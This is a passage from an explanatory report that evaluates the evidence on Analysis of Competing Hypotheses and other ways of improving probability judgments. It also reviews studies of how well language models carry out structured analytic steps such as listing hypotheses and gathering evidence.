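*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) reports a follow-up experiment in which people gave probabilities before and after using ACH. ACH did not improve accuracy and made the probabilities less coherent. Averages of several people's judgments were more accurate before ACH than after it. ACH users also counted two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence.

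Karvetski and colleagues also tested a method based on Bayes' theorem, which some might hope to use in place of ACH's scoring rule. It didn't improve accuracy or the handling of correlated evidence either. As with the shop owner's guesses, its results can only be as good as the likelihood ratios people supply.

In these two experiments the evidence came as exact and reliable percentages, which real analysts rarely get. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave six short cases with vaguer evidence to 227 Canadian university graduates recruited online. In each case the participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check that called one of these "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants with ratings such as "fairly reliable". The cases had no correct answer, so the researchers tested whether each person's judgments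 were consistent with one another.

The six cases formed three mirror-image pairs. Someone who gave a 70 percent probability that the suspect in one case was a gang member should have given a 70 percent probability of a street artist in its mirror image. On average, ACH users' answers to the two cases in a pair differed by 22 percentage points, and the control group's by 18. The difference is small and of borderline statistical significance, but it goes against the common belief that structure makes judgments more repeatable. In both groups, the two probabilities for a case typically added up to more than 100 percent. ACH users' answers were also no closer than the control group's to what Bayes' rule would give from each person's own interpretation of the evidence.

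The matrices from this experiment show another problem. Some participants had said beforehand that a claim from a certain kind of informant was no better than a coin toss, so such a claim should not have affected the result. Karvetski and Mandel estimate that ACH users gave these claims about a third of the weight they gave to evidence they considered certain. The control group did not fill in a matrix, so it is unclear whether ACH caused this or only made it visible.

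### How closely analysts followed the procedure

A defender of ACH could reply that many of these people didn't really use it. Of the 25 British analysts who had just taken the course, only five chose a tribe by counting contradictory evidence alone, as the procedure requires. Nineteen counted both supporting and contradictory evidence, and one counted only supporting evidence. Only one analyst applied the rating scale consistently. Dhami and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

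This reply has some merit, but it doesn't justify the scoring rule. The most common departure from the official version of ACH was to count support as well as contradiction. That brings an analyst closer to Bayes' rule, so it should have helped the ACH group. Dhami and colleagues regard it as an improvement on the official version.

Agencies also change the procedure themselves. Analysts following the British defense ministry's manual estimate how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, convert that estimate to a score from 0 to 4, and add up the scores. This likelihood is the right quantity to estimate, but Bayes' rule would multiply the numbers rather than add them. The manual still calls this method ACH, but it differs from Heuer's, so an experiment on one version may reveal little about the other.

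The control group also used parts of ACH. Twenty of its 25 members reorganized the information without being asked, and 16 of those drew a matrix, 14 with the hypotheses across the top as Heuer recommends. All 25 were also told to consider the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic evidence and say why they had rejected the alternatives, which are three of the main ideas in ACH. So the experiment compared the full eight-step procedure with a short prompt containing some of its best parts, and the control group did about as well or slightly better.

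### The evidence in ACH's favor

In 2004, Cheikes and colleagues could cite only one experiment, by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant whose paper the Joint Military Intelligence College published in 2000. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), he found that ACH offered a significant advantage over less formal approaches. But Cheikes and colleagues report that ACH helped intelligence analysts find the correct answer to only one of his two problems.

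Stephen Coulthart was more positive in his 2017 review of 12 techniques, concluding that ACH was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues call this conclusion unwarranted because the studies available at the time were small, often lacked a proper control group and almost never measured accuracy. They are hardly neutral, having published several of the experiments that cast doubt on ACH, but their description of the earlier studies is fair.

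The early software tests illustrate the problem. Pirolli and colleagues compared the Palo Alto program with paper in 2004, but both groups filled in matrices, so the comparison can't show whether having a matrix helps. A 2008 study tested CACHE, a version for people working together from different places, with nine teams of three students, all of whom used ACH. Confirmation bias appeared in every kind of team and was stronger when the members started out with similar beliefs, but the study can't show whether the teams would have been more biased without the software.

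Two other small studies compared ACH with other methods. In one, 27 junior engineers used either ACH or one of two other techniques, and the ACH users did not consistently do better. In the other, 20 students used either plain ACH or a version that also made them write out their premises and answer critical questions about their arguments. Students using the second version produced more complete analyses with more explicit assumptions. Dhami and colleagues say it is unclear whether this would reduce bias or improve accuracy.

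In a small RAND pilot on SATs in general, Artner and colleagues compared finished intelligence reports and found that those using SATs generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications. Readers may well value that breadth, even if the main judgment is no more accurate. But the analysts were not randomly assigned to use SATs, so the reports may have differed for other reasons. For example, an analyst with more time might both choose a structured technique and consider more outcomes.

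Practitioners also value ACH for the audit trail it leaves. That trail can be useful even if ACH doesn't improve accuracy, but only if the analyst's conclusion comes from the matrix. In the tribe experiment, only 16 of the 25 ACH users reached final conclusions that matched their own revised matrices. A colleague checking the work of the other nine would have found reasoning that supported a different conclusion from the one the analyst gave. In the control group, 16 analysts' work was clear enough to check, and all 16 reached conclusions that matched their reasoning.

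### How much the null results can rule out

A study with few participants can easily miss a real effect. If *d* is the true difference between two groups in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With 25 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations (*d* = 0.8) or more, which psychologists conventionally call a large effect. The difference in average error in the tribe experiment was 0.43 standard deviations. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 85 people per group, and with 25 the chance of finding it was only about one in three. The experiment therefore can't establish that ACH makes analysts less accurate, and the paper's claim that analysts left to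 their own devices "performed better" goes somewhat too far.

The same data are more informative about whether ACH helps. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in error is wide, running from 0.02 in ACH's favor to 0.11 against it, but most of that range corresponds to ACH increasing error. An improvement of more than 0.02, or about a tenth of the control group's error, is therefore hard to reconcile with the results.

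The larger experiments further limit how much ACH is likely to help. With 227 people, Karvetski and Mandel could reliably detect a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. Otzipka and Volbert wanted 206 participants but couldn't find enough people with the right knowledge, so they settled for an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Neither experiment rules out a small benefit, but ACH takes time, and a benefit too small for such studies to detect might not justify it.

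A more serious objection is that the tribe problem gave the analysts every hypothesis and every item of evidence. This left almost nothing to do in the first two steps of ACH, in which an analyst thinks of alternatives and works out what evidence to look for. Almost everyone in both groups listed all four tribes, which the problem had named. If ACH mainly helps by making people think of an explanation they would have missed, this experiment couldn't have shown it. Mandel and colleagues accept that real problems are murkier than theirs, but see no reason why ACH should help with a hard problem when it doesn't help with an easy one. It might help if the hard problem requires analysts to think of the hypotheses themselves.

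An analyst can also keep track of 12 clues without a matrix. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* claims that ACH is especially effective when there is a lot of data to absorb. The MITRE experiment is the best test of that claim because it had 60 items with conflicting expert testimony. It found no benefit for experienced analysts, but it had so few participants that the result is weak evidence either way.

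The "correct" answer to the tribe problem is also open to question, because Mandel and colleagues calculated it by assuming that the clues were independent within each tribe. They acknowledge that the problem doesn't require this assumption, but they found no sign that any analyst thought the clues were dependent.

Assuming independence can change which tribe is most probable. The captured man speaks both of the region's languages. Half of the Conda speak one and three-quarters speak the other, while a quarter of the Dengo speak each. If the two are independent, 37.5 percent of the Conda and 6.25 percent of the Dengo speak both, so speaking both favors Conda by 6 to 1. But people who know one language may be more likely to know another. If 10 percent of the Dengo spoke both and nothing else changed, the ratio would drop to 3.75 to 1, and Dengo would become slightly more probable than Conda.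 An analyst whom the researchers marked wrong for choosing Dengo might then have been right.

This weakens the figures for error and for choosing the correct tribe, though both groups faced the same benchmark. It doesn't affect the finding that the probabilities added up to far more than 1, which is an error whatever the right answer is.

### Which parts seem to help and which to harm

Rating every item of evidence against every hypothesis is the best-supported part of ACH. It probably explains why ACH users were better at telling which clues mattered, and it may also have made them less likely to overlook a clue. Both results come from a single experiment with 50 people, but the first effect was very large.

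Checking whether a conclusion depends on a few assumptions is harder to assess. Fifteen ACH users did this and only one control analyst did, but only the ACH users had been asked to. The result shows that people will often carry out this step when asked, but none of the experiments tested whether it improves their judgment. The final step, naming future events that would change one's mind, had no obvious effect on bias. The ACH users listed 22 events that would support their conclusion, 19 that would count against it and 27 that could do either.

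The scoring seems to do the most harm. Reducing percentages to a five-point scale discards information, and 20 of the 25 ACH users tied at least two tribes, compared with 3 of the 16 control analysts whose rankings were clear. ACH users were also much less likely to use base rates, and the procedure has no step for considering them.

Ignoring supporting evidence may also make people slower to react when a source turns out to be unreliable. In the test of Dutch analysts and cadets, a second version of one problem lowered the credibility of some of the evidence enough to change the best answer. Of those who had balanced both kinds of evidence, 98 percent changed their answer, compared with a third of the nine people who relied only on contradictions, as ACH requires. With so few people, the second figure is very uncertain, but the effect is plausible because someone who never counted the supporting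 evidence has no reason to change her mind when it loses credibility.

The layout of the table may also matter. In an experiment in the 2024 paper, 161 staff and students at a British university saw the same 12 items of evidence about two hypotheses in one of three formats. The ratings were already filled in, so participants only had to choose a hypothesis. As in the Dutch test, their choice showed whether they had relied on supporting evidence alone. About 67 percent did so when they read the information as text, and 62 percent did when they saw Heuer's layout, with hypotheses across the top. The figure was 39 percent when each hypothesis had its own row instead.

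The authors suggest that people read across a row more easily than down a column, and that a row for each hypothesis lets them see all the evidence for and against it at once. If the layout made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the two tables would occur about one time in fifty. That is moderately strong evidence for a result that nobody had predicted from Heuer's account, but it comes from one problem and shows only how people weighed the evidence, not whether they were right.

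Heuer's layout may still be better for the earlier step of rating evidence, because it puts an item's ratings under all the hypotheses side by side. A program could offer both layouts, though none of these experiments tested that combination. The shop owner could rate the failed payments against each of her three explanations, and the program could then swap the table's rows and columns so that she sees all the ratings for the checkout fault in one row before deciding.

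## Other ways to improve a person's judgment

In the tribe experiment, the analysts who used ACH and those who didn't both made larger errors than someone would have made by ignoring every clue and repeating the base rates. That leaves plenty of room for other methods to help. Some change which possibilities a person considers, some change how she combines the evidence, and some correct only her final number.

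### Changing what a person considers

The simplest method is to tell people to consider the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that several biases share a cause: people fail to think of possibilities that contradict their current beliefs. Telling someone to be fair doesn't supply those possibilities, and she probably thinks she is being fair already. In one of their two experiments, people with firm views on the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. The researchers asked some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite. That question reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. The second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had a similar result.

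The same method works against anchoring. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against a figure they had just heard were less swayed by it. A brief prompt of this kind also reduced anchoring in a later survey experiment with 1,221 British public managers and employees. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large anchoring effect overall, but a smaller one or none in studies that tried to counter it.

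The evidence that the method works is stronger than the evidence for the theory behind it. Mussweiler and colleagues think that a figure brings to mind facts that fit it, and that listing objections brings to mind facts that don't. But the results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, fit that theory less well than the older idea that people start from the figure and adjust too little. The experiment did confirm that debiasing reduces anchoring.

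In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the anchor, so they knew that moving away from it was an improvement. Outside the laboratory, listing reasons against a belief may weaken it even if the belief is correct.

In a premortem, everyone considers the opposite outcome by assuming that the plan has failed and listing reasons why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) says this helps partly because it makes it safe to voice doubts, which people are often reluctant to do during planning. The shop owner could try it alone on her plan to cut prices. She would imagine that it is May, that she has matched her rival's prices, and that orders are still down. "Customers couldn't pay" would then be a fairly obvious reason to write down.

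Klein cites research from 1989 in which imagining that an event had already happened made people 30 percent better at identifying reasons for it. Collins writes in *The premortem* that this figure measures how many reasons people came up with, not whether the reasons were right, and calls the evidence for premortems "thin". Collins also describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. But lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than the students had thought, which can't be checked because the plan was hypothetical.

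People may also find a problem and not act on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams at the start of year-long projects. The average team thought of about 18 reasons its game might fail and 17 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main worries, but few teams simplified their designs.

*Problems with Premortems* (2021), a summary of several studies, reports that premortems reduced overconfidence but also tended to make people blame the imagined failure on bad luck or the weather rather than on their own skill or effort. The shop owner might write that her rival cut prices again and never consider her own checkout page.

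A devil's advocate can raise objections that a person wouldn't think of. The CIA managers who resisted the idea in 1974 suspected that people would discount objections from someone playing a role, and later experiments support that suspicion. In work published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who heard from a sincere dissenter with people who heard from an assigned devil's advocate. Those who heard sincere dissent came up with more and better solutions. An assigned advocate also seemed to prompt people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. The finding concerns how widely people think, not how accurate they are, because the researchers assessed ideas and didn't check answers.

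Nobody can produce sincere dissent on demand, though. A manager can only find people who already disagree and make it easier for them to speak. Klein's premortem may make speaking easier than a formal devil's advocate does, because everyone has to give reasons the plan could fail, so people with real doubts don't stand out.

Training aims to change how someone approaches every question, without a prompt each time. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a 40-minute session on 116 master's students and 56 analysts, who made up more than half of the national risk analysts in one European country. The session combined a short lecture on biases with a group exercise based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Afterward, both groups were less inclined to test a hypothesis only with evidence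 that could confirm it, but the analysts still showed this bias on at least 35 percent of test items. No untrained group took the tests twice, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Both groups also rated themselves as less biased than the average person, and these ratings were unrelated to how biased they were. People are therefore poor judges of whether they need such help.

Two members of the same team had earlier worked on a study that is more informative about decisions. As a hidden test, 290 graduate students solved a business case modeled on the Challenger launch, either before or after training, depending on their course schedule. Trained students were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. Because the case had a better and a worse answer, this is evidence that training can improve decisions as well as reduce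 bias.

### Changing how a person combines evidence

Someone can consider all the right evidence and still combine it badly. Short courses in Bayesian reasoning address this by replacing percentages with counts of cases, known as natural frequencies, such as the counts of the pilot's true and false reports in Heuer's fighter-plane problem.

*Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) gives a medical example. Of 1,000 women aged 40 who attend routine screening, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive. A woman with a positive result therefore has an 8 in 103 chance of having cancer, or nearly 8 percent. In an earlier study that presented the same facts as percentages, 95 out of 100 physicians gave answers roughly ten times too high. The counts help because they already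 contain the base rate, so anyone who starts with 10 women who have cancer and 990 who don't can't easily forget that the disease is rare.

Mandel used tree diagrams to teach this method to 43 trainees at Canada's military intelligence school, and gave them eight problems before the lesson and eight after. In one problem, 42 percent of Group A and 2 percent of Group B had a certain trait. The groups were equally large, so a person with the trait had a 95 percent chance of belonging to Group A. A common mistake is to answer 42 percent, which confuses the chance that a member of Group A has the trait with the chance that a person with the trait belongs to Group A.

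The trainees also had to say which group each person belonged to. Before the lesson, 53 percent of them chose, on all eight problems, the group they had rated more probable, and afterward 83 percent did. The average sum of their probabilities for the two groups, which should be 1, rose from 0.91 to 0.99. These sums rose only on the kind of problem where they had been too low, so the lesson didn't simply make everyone give higher numbers.

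These are large gains from a brief lesson, but Mandel had no untrained group for comparison and tested people immediately. The gains may last, since in earlier experiments that he cites, people who learned with frequency diagrams did as well five weeks or three months later, while those who learned the formula lost much of what they had gained. A bigger limitation is that the two groups in his problems were always the same size, so the test couldn't show whether trainees had learned to use base rates, which ACH users rarely did in the tribe experiment. Mandel also concedes that Bayes' theorem is of limited use to analysts now, because they seldom have numbers to put into it.

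An argument map may be more useful when the evidence is written as prose. The analyst writes her conclusion in a box, places reasons and objections beneath it, and links any premises that support it only in combination. On the shop owner's map, "my rival cut prices" would support her conclusion only if linked to "my customers compare prices". Drawing that link reveals the same assumption a key assumptions check would.

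Charles Twardy, who taught a university course with argument-mapping software, reported in 2004 that the method improved students' critical thinking more than three times as much as other methods did. He compared his class with other courses rather than assigning students to methods at random, so differences between the students or teachers may explain part of the larger gain. A critical thinking test also doesn't measure whether someone reaches correct conclusions about real events.

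A tool that enforces a fixed order of steps may be less helpful than one that lets people work in their own way. TRACE, a web application that supports reasoning about intelligence problems, led to better reasoning than either no aid or a typical SAT, which was less flexible and had steps in a set order. But the developers were testing their own prototype on college graduates recruited online, and they measured the quality of reasoning, which can be high even when the conclusion is wrong.

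Heuer would have defended that measure. In a 2009 lecture he argued that accuracy is a problematic test of ACH, partly because it is hard to say whether a probability was accurate. This is true of a single judgment, but a scoring rule can assess a large number of them. Forecasting training relies on one such rule, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who sees her scores over many questions can learn whether the events she calls 80 percent likely happen 80 percent of the time.

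The US intelligence community sponsored a four-year series of tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast political events. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved volunteers' Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with untrained volunteers. Such training can include advice as simple as Mandel's example of not answering 50 percent merely because you are unsure. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2016) followed forecasters' confidence over time and found that it roughly matched their accuracy, and that training reduced the slight overconfidence that remained.

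This is the most direct evidence that a method makes people more accurate, since real events determined the scores. The evidence applies best to questions that events will soon answer. The shop owner may never learn for certain why her orders fell in February, so she may get no feedback on that judgment.

### Correcting the answer afterward

Coherentization starts from the fact that some sets of probabilities can't all be right. Suppose an analyst gives four hypotheses probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and exactly one of them must be true. The numbers add up to 1.2. Coherentization finds the set that adds up to 1 and is closest to hers, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. Here the solution is to spread the excess of 0.2 equally and subtract 0.05 from each number, which gives 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. The distance between the two sets is:

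√(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.10

If equal subtraction would make a probability negative, a computer has to search for the nearest set in which none is below zero.

A simpler method, normalization, divides each number by the total, which would give about 0.17, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.25. It keeps the ratios between the probabilities, so the third hypothesis remains twice as probable as the first, whereas equal subtraction makes it 2.3 times as probable. Neither method changes the order of the hypotheses.

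Mandel and colleagues applied coherentization to the 50 British analysts' answers in the tribe experiment. The average error fell 35 percent, from 0.23 to 0.15. Normalization did slightly better, with an error of 0.13. Averaging the coherentized answers of all 50 analysts then reduced the error to 0.09, 61 percent below the original.

Those percentages are less impressive than they sound, because much of the gain is arithmetic. Mandel and colleagues also generated random probabilities for the four tribes. Coherentizing these reduced their error from 0.33 to 0.21, about 36 percent, even though they contained no information. Averaging reduced error about as much in the random answers as in the analysts' answers. When errors are random, the average of many answers moves toward 25 percent for each tribe. Answering 25 percent for every tribe would have given an error of about 0.14, slightly lower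 than the typical analyst's error after coherentization.

However, the average of the analysts' answers did reflect some knowledge. As more analysts were added, the average ranked the four tribes more accurately, which did not happen with random answers. The final error of 0.09 is also clearly lower than 0.14, though only about the same as the error from repeating the base rates.

Most of the reduction in error came from the first few analysts. Adding a second analyst and then a third significantly raised the chance of a smaller error, but no later addition did. Mandel and colleagues also tried giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent. Under their formula, someone who gave all four tribes 50 percent would count for 8 percent as much as someone whose answers added up to 100 percent. This weighting did no better than a plain average, although it had helped in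 earlier research on general knowledge. The researchers suggest that in those earlier studies, the more coherent people may have been the ones who knew the facts, while in the tribe problem everyone had the same facts.

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person and leaves those that everyone shares. A technique that pushes all its users in the same direction could therefore make their average worse. Karvetski and Mandel note that in an earlier experiment, averages of judgments made before ACH did better than averages of judgments made afterward, and that the gap grew with the size of the group. This may be because ACH introduced errors that its users shared.

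Intelligence agencies have some experience with these methods. Mandel and colleagues cite a classified US prediction market in which analysts' combined forecasts were substantially more accurate than the same forecasts made conventionally. They also cite a study in which strategic forecasts were too cautious, and moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent eliminated much of that error. But *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) found that US agencies struggled to make crowd forecasts a regular part of their analysis.

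### What each method asks of the user

Suppose the shop owner gives 80 percent to her rival's prices, 40 to a checkout fault and 30 to the post-holiday lull. Coherentization adjusts these estimates so that they total 100 percent, giving about 63, 23 and 13. It needs only the three numbers, so software could do it instantly. Her estimate for the rival falls only because the original total was too high. If she overrated that explanation because she never opened the payment log, coherentization doesn't lead her to open it, and the rival still ranks first. Nor does it change how she approaches her next question.

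Averaging her answer with two friends' answers could change the ranking, but she needs friends who will make different mistakes. If all three have read only the angry email about prices, the average will have the same bias.

Considering the opposite could correct her bias at its source by prompting her to check the log. But it takes a few minutes of honest effort on every question, and she could easily do it halfheartedly. A single lesson in natural frequencies would take an hour or two. It would prompt her to count how many past Februaries brought a similar fall, but not to look for evidence she had never thought of.

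People can combine questioning their first answer with averaging several estimates. In 2009, the psychologists Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, then to assume that their first answer was wrong, think about why, and estimate again. The average of a person's two answers was more accurate than the first answer alone. This gives someone working alone part of the benefit of a second opinion, and she doesn't have to choose between her two answers.

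### Joining forecasts to structured techniques

Unlike SATs, forecasting could also let analysts check later whether a judgment was good. The RAND paper *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes that analysts use forecasting to supplement, not replace, techniques such as scenario planning and red-team analysis.

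A second proposal, from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, sets out how this might work. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, starts with scenarios, which describe plausible futures without giving their probabilities. Analysts break each scenario down into the forces behind it and the early signs that it is happening. They turn the most informative signs into questions with definite answers, and a crowd of forecasters assigns probabilities. The analysts then incorporate these probabilities into the scenarios, and they reconsider a scenario if a question turns out in a way that contradicts an important assumption. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, similarly suggests using forecasts to trigger reviews of the assumptions behind military plans.

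These proposals are untested, but they would strengthen a weak part of ACH. In its last step, the analyst lists future events that would change their mind, but doesn't estimate how likely the events are or set a date by which they should happen. The shop owner could write down a 10 percent chance that more than one payment in 20 will fail next week. If that many do fail, she has a specific reason to doubt her theory about prices. She can also check her calibration if she makes enough of these forecasts.

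## How well language models carry out the steps themselves

The British analysts who used ACH in the tribe experiment were good at picking out the useful clues but poor at turning them into probabilities. Language models also do some steps better than others. Software can send a model a separate request for each step, so researchers can test the steps one at a time, without a user whose opinions might sway the answers.

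### A working pipeline

Scott Roberts, who teaches cybersecurity at Utah State University, built three small web tools that run SATs with a language model. Roberts (2025), in *LLM SATs FTW*, the slides for a conference talk, complains that the techniques are hard to learn, work best in teams and "take too long to execute effectively". His ACH tool starts from a question. The example in the talk is who was behind the XZ backdoor, a hidden entry point that someone planted in a compression program used on many Linux systems. The tool then works in this order:

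1. One request asks the model for a list of hypotheses.
2. A set of requests asks for evidence for and against each hypothesis.
3. Another set asks the model to score each hypothesis on that evidence.
4. The tool saves everything in a spreadsheet file for a person to review.

A third-party summary of Roberts's blog post, also called *LLM SATs FTW*, adds that the model was GPT-4, that scores ran from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly for), and that the tool totaled them for each hypothesis. The reviewer could then add evidence, change scores and make the final decision.

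This differs from Heuer's ACH, because supporting evidence counts. Adding up scores can even approximate Bayes' rule, since taking logarithms turns the multiplication of likelihood ratios into addition:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + log(ratio 1) + log(ratio 2) + ...

The approximation holds if each point multiplies probability by the same factor, the items are independent, the hypotheses start equally probable, and the model scores every hypothesis on the same evidence. The last condition is easy to break when the model is asked for evidence on each hypothesis separately. Suppose it lists six weak items for the shop owner's theory about prices, worth +2 each, and two strong items for a checkout fault, worth +5 each. If it scores each hypothesis only on its own list, the price theory wins 12 to 10 because its list is longer.

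Mistakes made early in the pipeline are also harder to catch. A bad score in the third step affects one cell, and a reviewer who reads the row can correct it. Evidence invented in the second step may have a plausible score, so the reviewer has to check the source. If the first request never produces "checkout fault", no later request will look for failed payments, and the reviewer gets a table that looks complete but lacks that column. Roberts's slides include no test of accuracy, and his example could not have been used for one because the attacker's identity was not public.

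### Listing hypotheses

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested whether models can propose good hypotheses before anyone has reached a conclusion. They used 988 documents that experts wrote afterward, including research papers, companies' accounts of software failures, and US government reports on transport and chemical accidents. GPT-5.4 turned each document into a briefing that kept facts such as timestamps, instrument readings and maintenance history but left out conclusions and statements about causes. In the 625 scientific cases, a model had to propose one hypothesis and a plan for testing it. In the other 363, from finance, IT and accident investigation, it could propose any number of hypotheses, with evidence for each.

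Many different answers to such a case can be good, so the researchers had a separate model compare two answers to the same case and pick the better one, rather than marking each against an answer key. The judging model considered how well the hypotheses fit the facts, how much insight they offered and how well the evidence supported them. For longer lists, it also considered breadth, overlap and usefulness to an investigator. The researchers turned the wins and losses into a rating that starts at 1,500 and works much like a chess rating.

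Of the 15 models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 scored highest, at about 1,654 and 1,653, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 1,631. Hypotheses extracted from the experts' own documents scored 1,591, and the weakest model, Kimi K2.5, scored 1,290. The ranking seems reliable, since a second judge model produced the same top three and human experts who compared 1,500 pairs ranked the models in nearly the same order overall, though agreement was much weaker in biomedical science.

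Whether the best models beat the experts is less certain, because the experts' ranking varied with the judge and the scoring method. The first judge ranked the experts' hypotheses fourth when comparing pairs of answers but first when scoring each answer from 1 to 5. The second judge ranked them seventh.

The ratings also don't show how often a model's list included the true cause, which matters most in the first step of ACH. Zhong and colleagues used a model to extract the reference hypotheses. For accident reports, they told it to find the agency's stated probable cause and then deliberately approach the case from a different angle. The judge rewarded hypotheses that looked worth investigating. That is a reasonable standard for a brainstorming partner, but a list can meet it and still omit the true cause.

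The study also had each model answer every case again with access to a library of 12 SATs, including ACH, a premortem, devil's advocacy and a key assumptions check. The model could choose several and run them in sequence before answering. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points, while Opus 4.6 lost 58, and the share of comparisons it won fell from 72 percent to 57 percent. Across the 15 models, the average change was almost exactly zero.

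That average combines two types of case with opposite results. In the scientific fields, where the answer could contain only one hypothesis, the techniques lowered ratings by about 25 points on average, and only 3 of the 15 models improved. In finance, IT and accident investigation, they raised ratings by about 25 points, and 11 models improved. Zhong and colleagues published the ratings for each field but did not test this comparison, so it needs confirming on new cases. The difference is plausible because techniques for widening a list of explanations are of little use when the list can have only one entry. The finance, IT and accident cases are also closer to the shop owner's problem and to intelligence work.

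None of this shows whether ACH, a premortem or devil's advocacy helped individually, because the models mixed techniques and the judge saw only the final answers. The library's ACH ranked hypotheses by inconsistency score, so it had all the faults of that rule. Its premortem assumed that the leading hypothesis was wrong, whereas Klein's assumes that a plan has failed.

One way the techniques could do harm was by narrowing the result. In several of the working records the researchers inspected, a model explored many possibilities but submitted only a few. A tool could avoid this by automatically keeping every hypothesis until someone gives a reason to drop it.

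A much smaller experiment suggests that breaking the work into steps can itself narrow the list of hypotheses. In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026) gave GPT-4, by then an old model, 10 documents about a fictional terrorist plot. One prompt asked for hypotheses straight away, and the other led the model through a fixed series of steps. The researchers compared the results with an answer key and with earlier work by amateurs recruited online.

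| Method | Hypotheses covered, out of 15 | Facts covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all at once | 10 (6 of them fully) | 6 (none fully) |
| GPT-4, step by step | 3 (all fully) | 9 (5 fully) |
| Online amateurs | 4 (all fully) | 17 (all fully) |

The exact numbers mean little because they come from one case and one model. But they suggest a sensible division of labor, in which a model first proposes hypotheses freely and then goes through the documents methodically for evidence. Li and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4 formed hypotheses while it was supposed to be extracting facts. Software that sends the requests one step at a time is therefore a more reliable way to keep the steps in order than an instruction to the model.

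### Gathering evidence

Roberts's tool asks the model to supply evidence. Without documents or a search engine, the model can draw only on what it learned in training, and it may make things up. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies, more than 20 of which named invented content as a concern. Only one measured how often a complete system for investigating public sources invented content. The rate was 4 percent, under favorable conditions that other researchers can't reproduce.

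Even a rate that low would matter in a matrix. If 4 percent of evidence items were false, independently of one another, a matrix with eight rows would contain at least one false item about 28 percent of the time (1 − 0.96⁸). Systems may do better now, or worse in messier conditions, but most studies in the review concern collecting and analyzing information, and few examine how to verify it.

Palmieri and colleagues also describe how much the form of a test can affect the result. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, GPT-4o scored 91 percent and human experts averaged 72 percent. But in a test modeled on analysts' real work, which involves sorting through reports, searching for context and writing an assessment, no model described complex attackers well enough to satisfy analysts.

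A model that has the files has less need to invent anything, but it can still misread them. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 229 questions about 25 security incidents, for which they had to examine items such as memory records and network traffic. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored over 80 percent on questions about how an attacker ran malicious code, while older models stayed below 65 percent. On questions about how the attacker first got in, GPT-5 scored 67 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71 percent, both below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 74 percent. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, but the results show that a newer model can improve at interpreting one kind of evidence but not another.

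Two years earlier, models were clearly weak at connecting evidence across documents. Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, gave models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 training exercises containing 41 to 111 intelligence reports, some of them irrelevant. The models tended to summarize the reports instead of working out the plot, regardless of how the researchers worded the request. A memory that grouped related reports helped the models separate relevant from irrelevant ones, but their explanations of the plot remained superficial. The models struggled partly because they could read much less text at once than newer models can.

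Heuer's second step also calls for a list of assumptions, and Roberts built a tool to produce one. He tested it on a report about North Korean IT workers who take jobs abroad under false identities. The tool listed as an assumption that these workers use false identities and front companies. That looks like something the report was written to show, and calling it an assumption doesn't reveal what the argument depends on. The *LLM SATs FTW* summary adds that the model had to read the report in pieces and often missed evidence in other pieces.

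### Looking for evidence against a hypothesis

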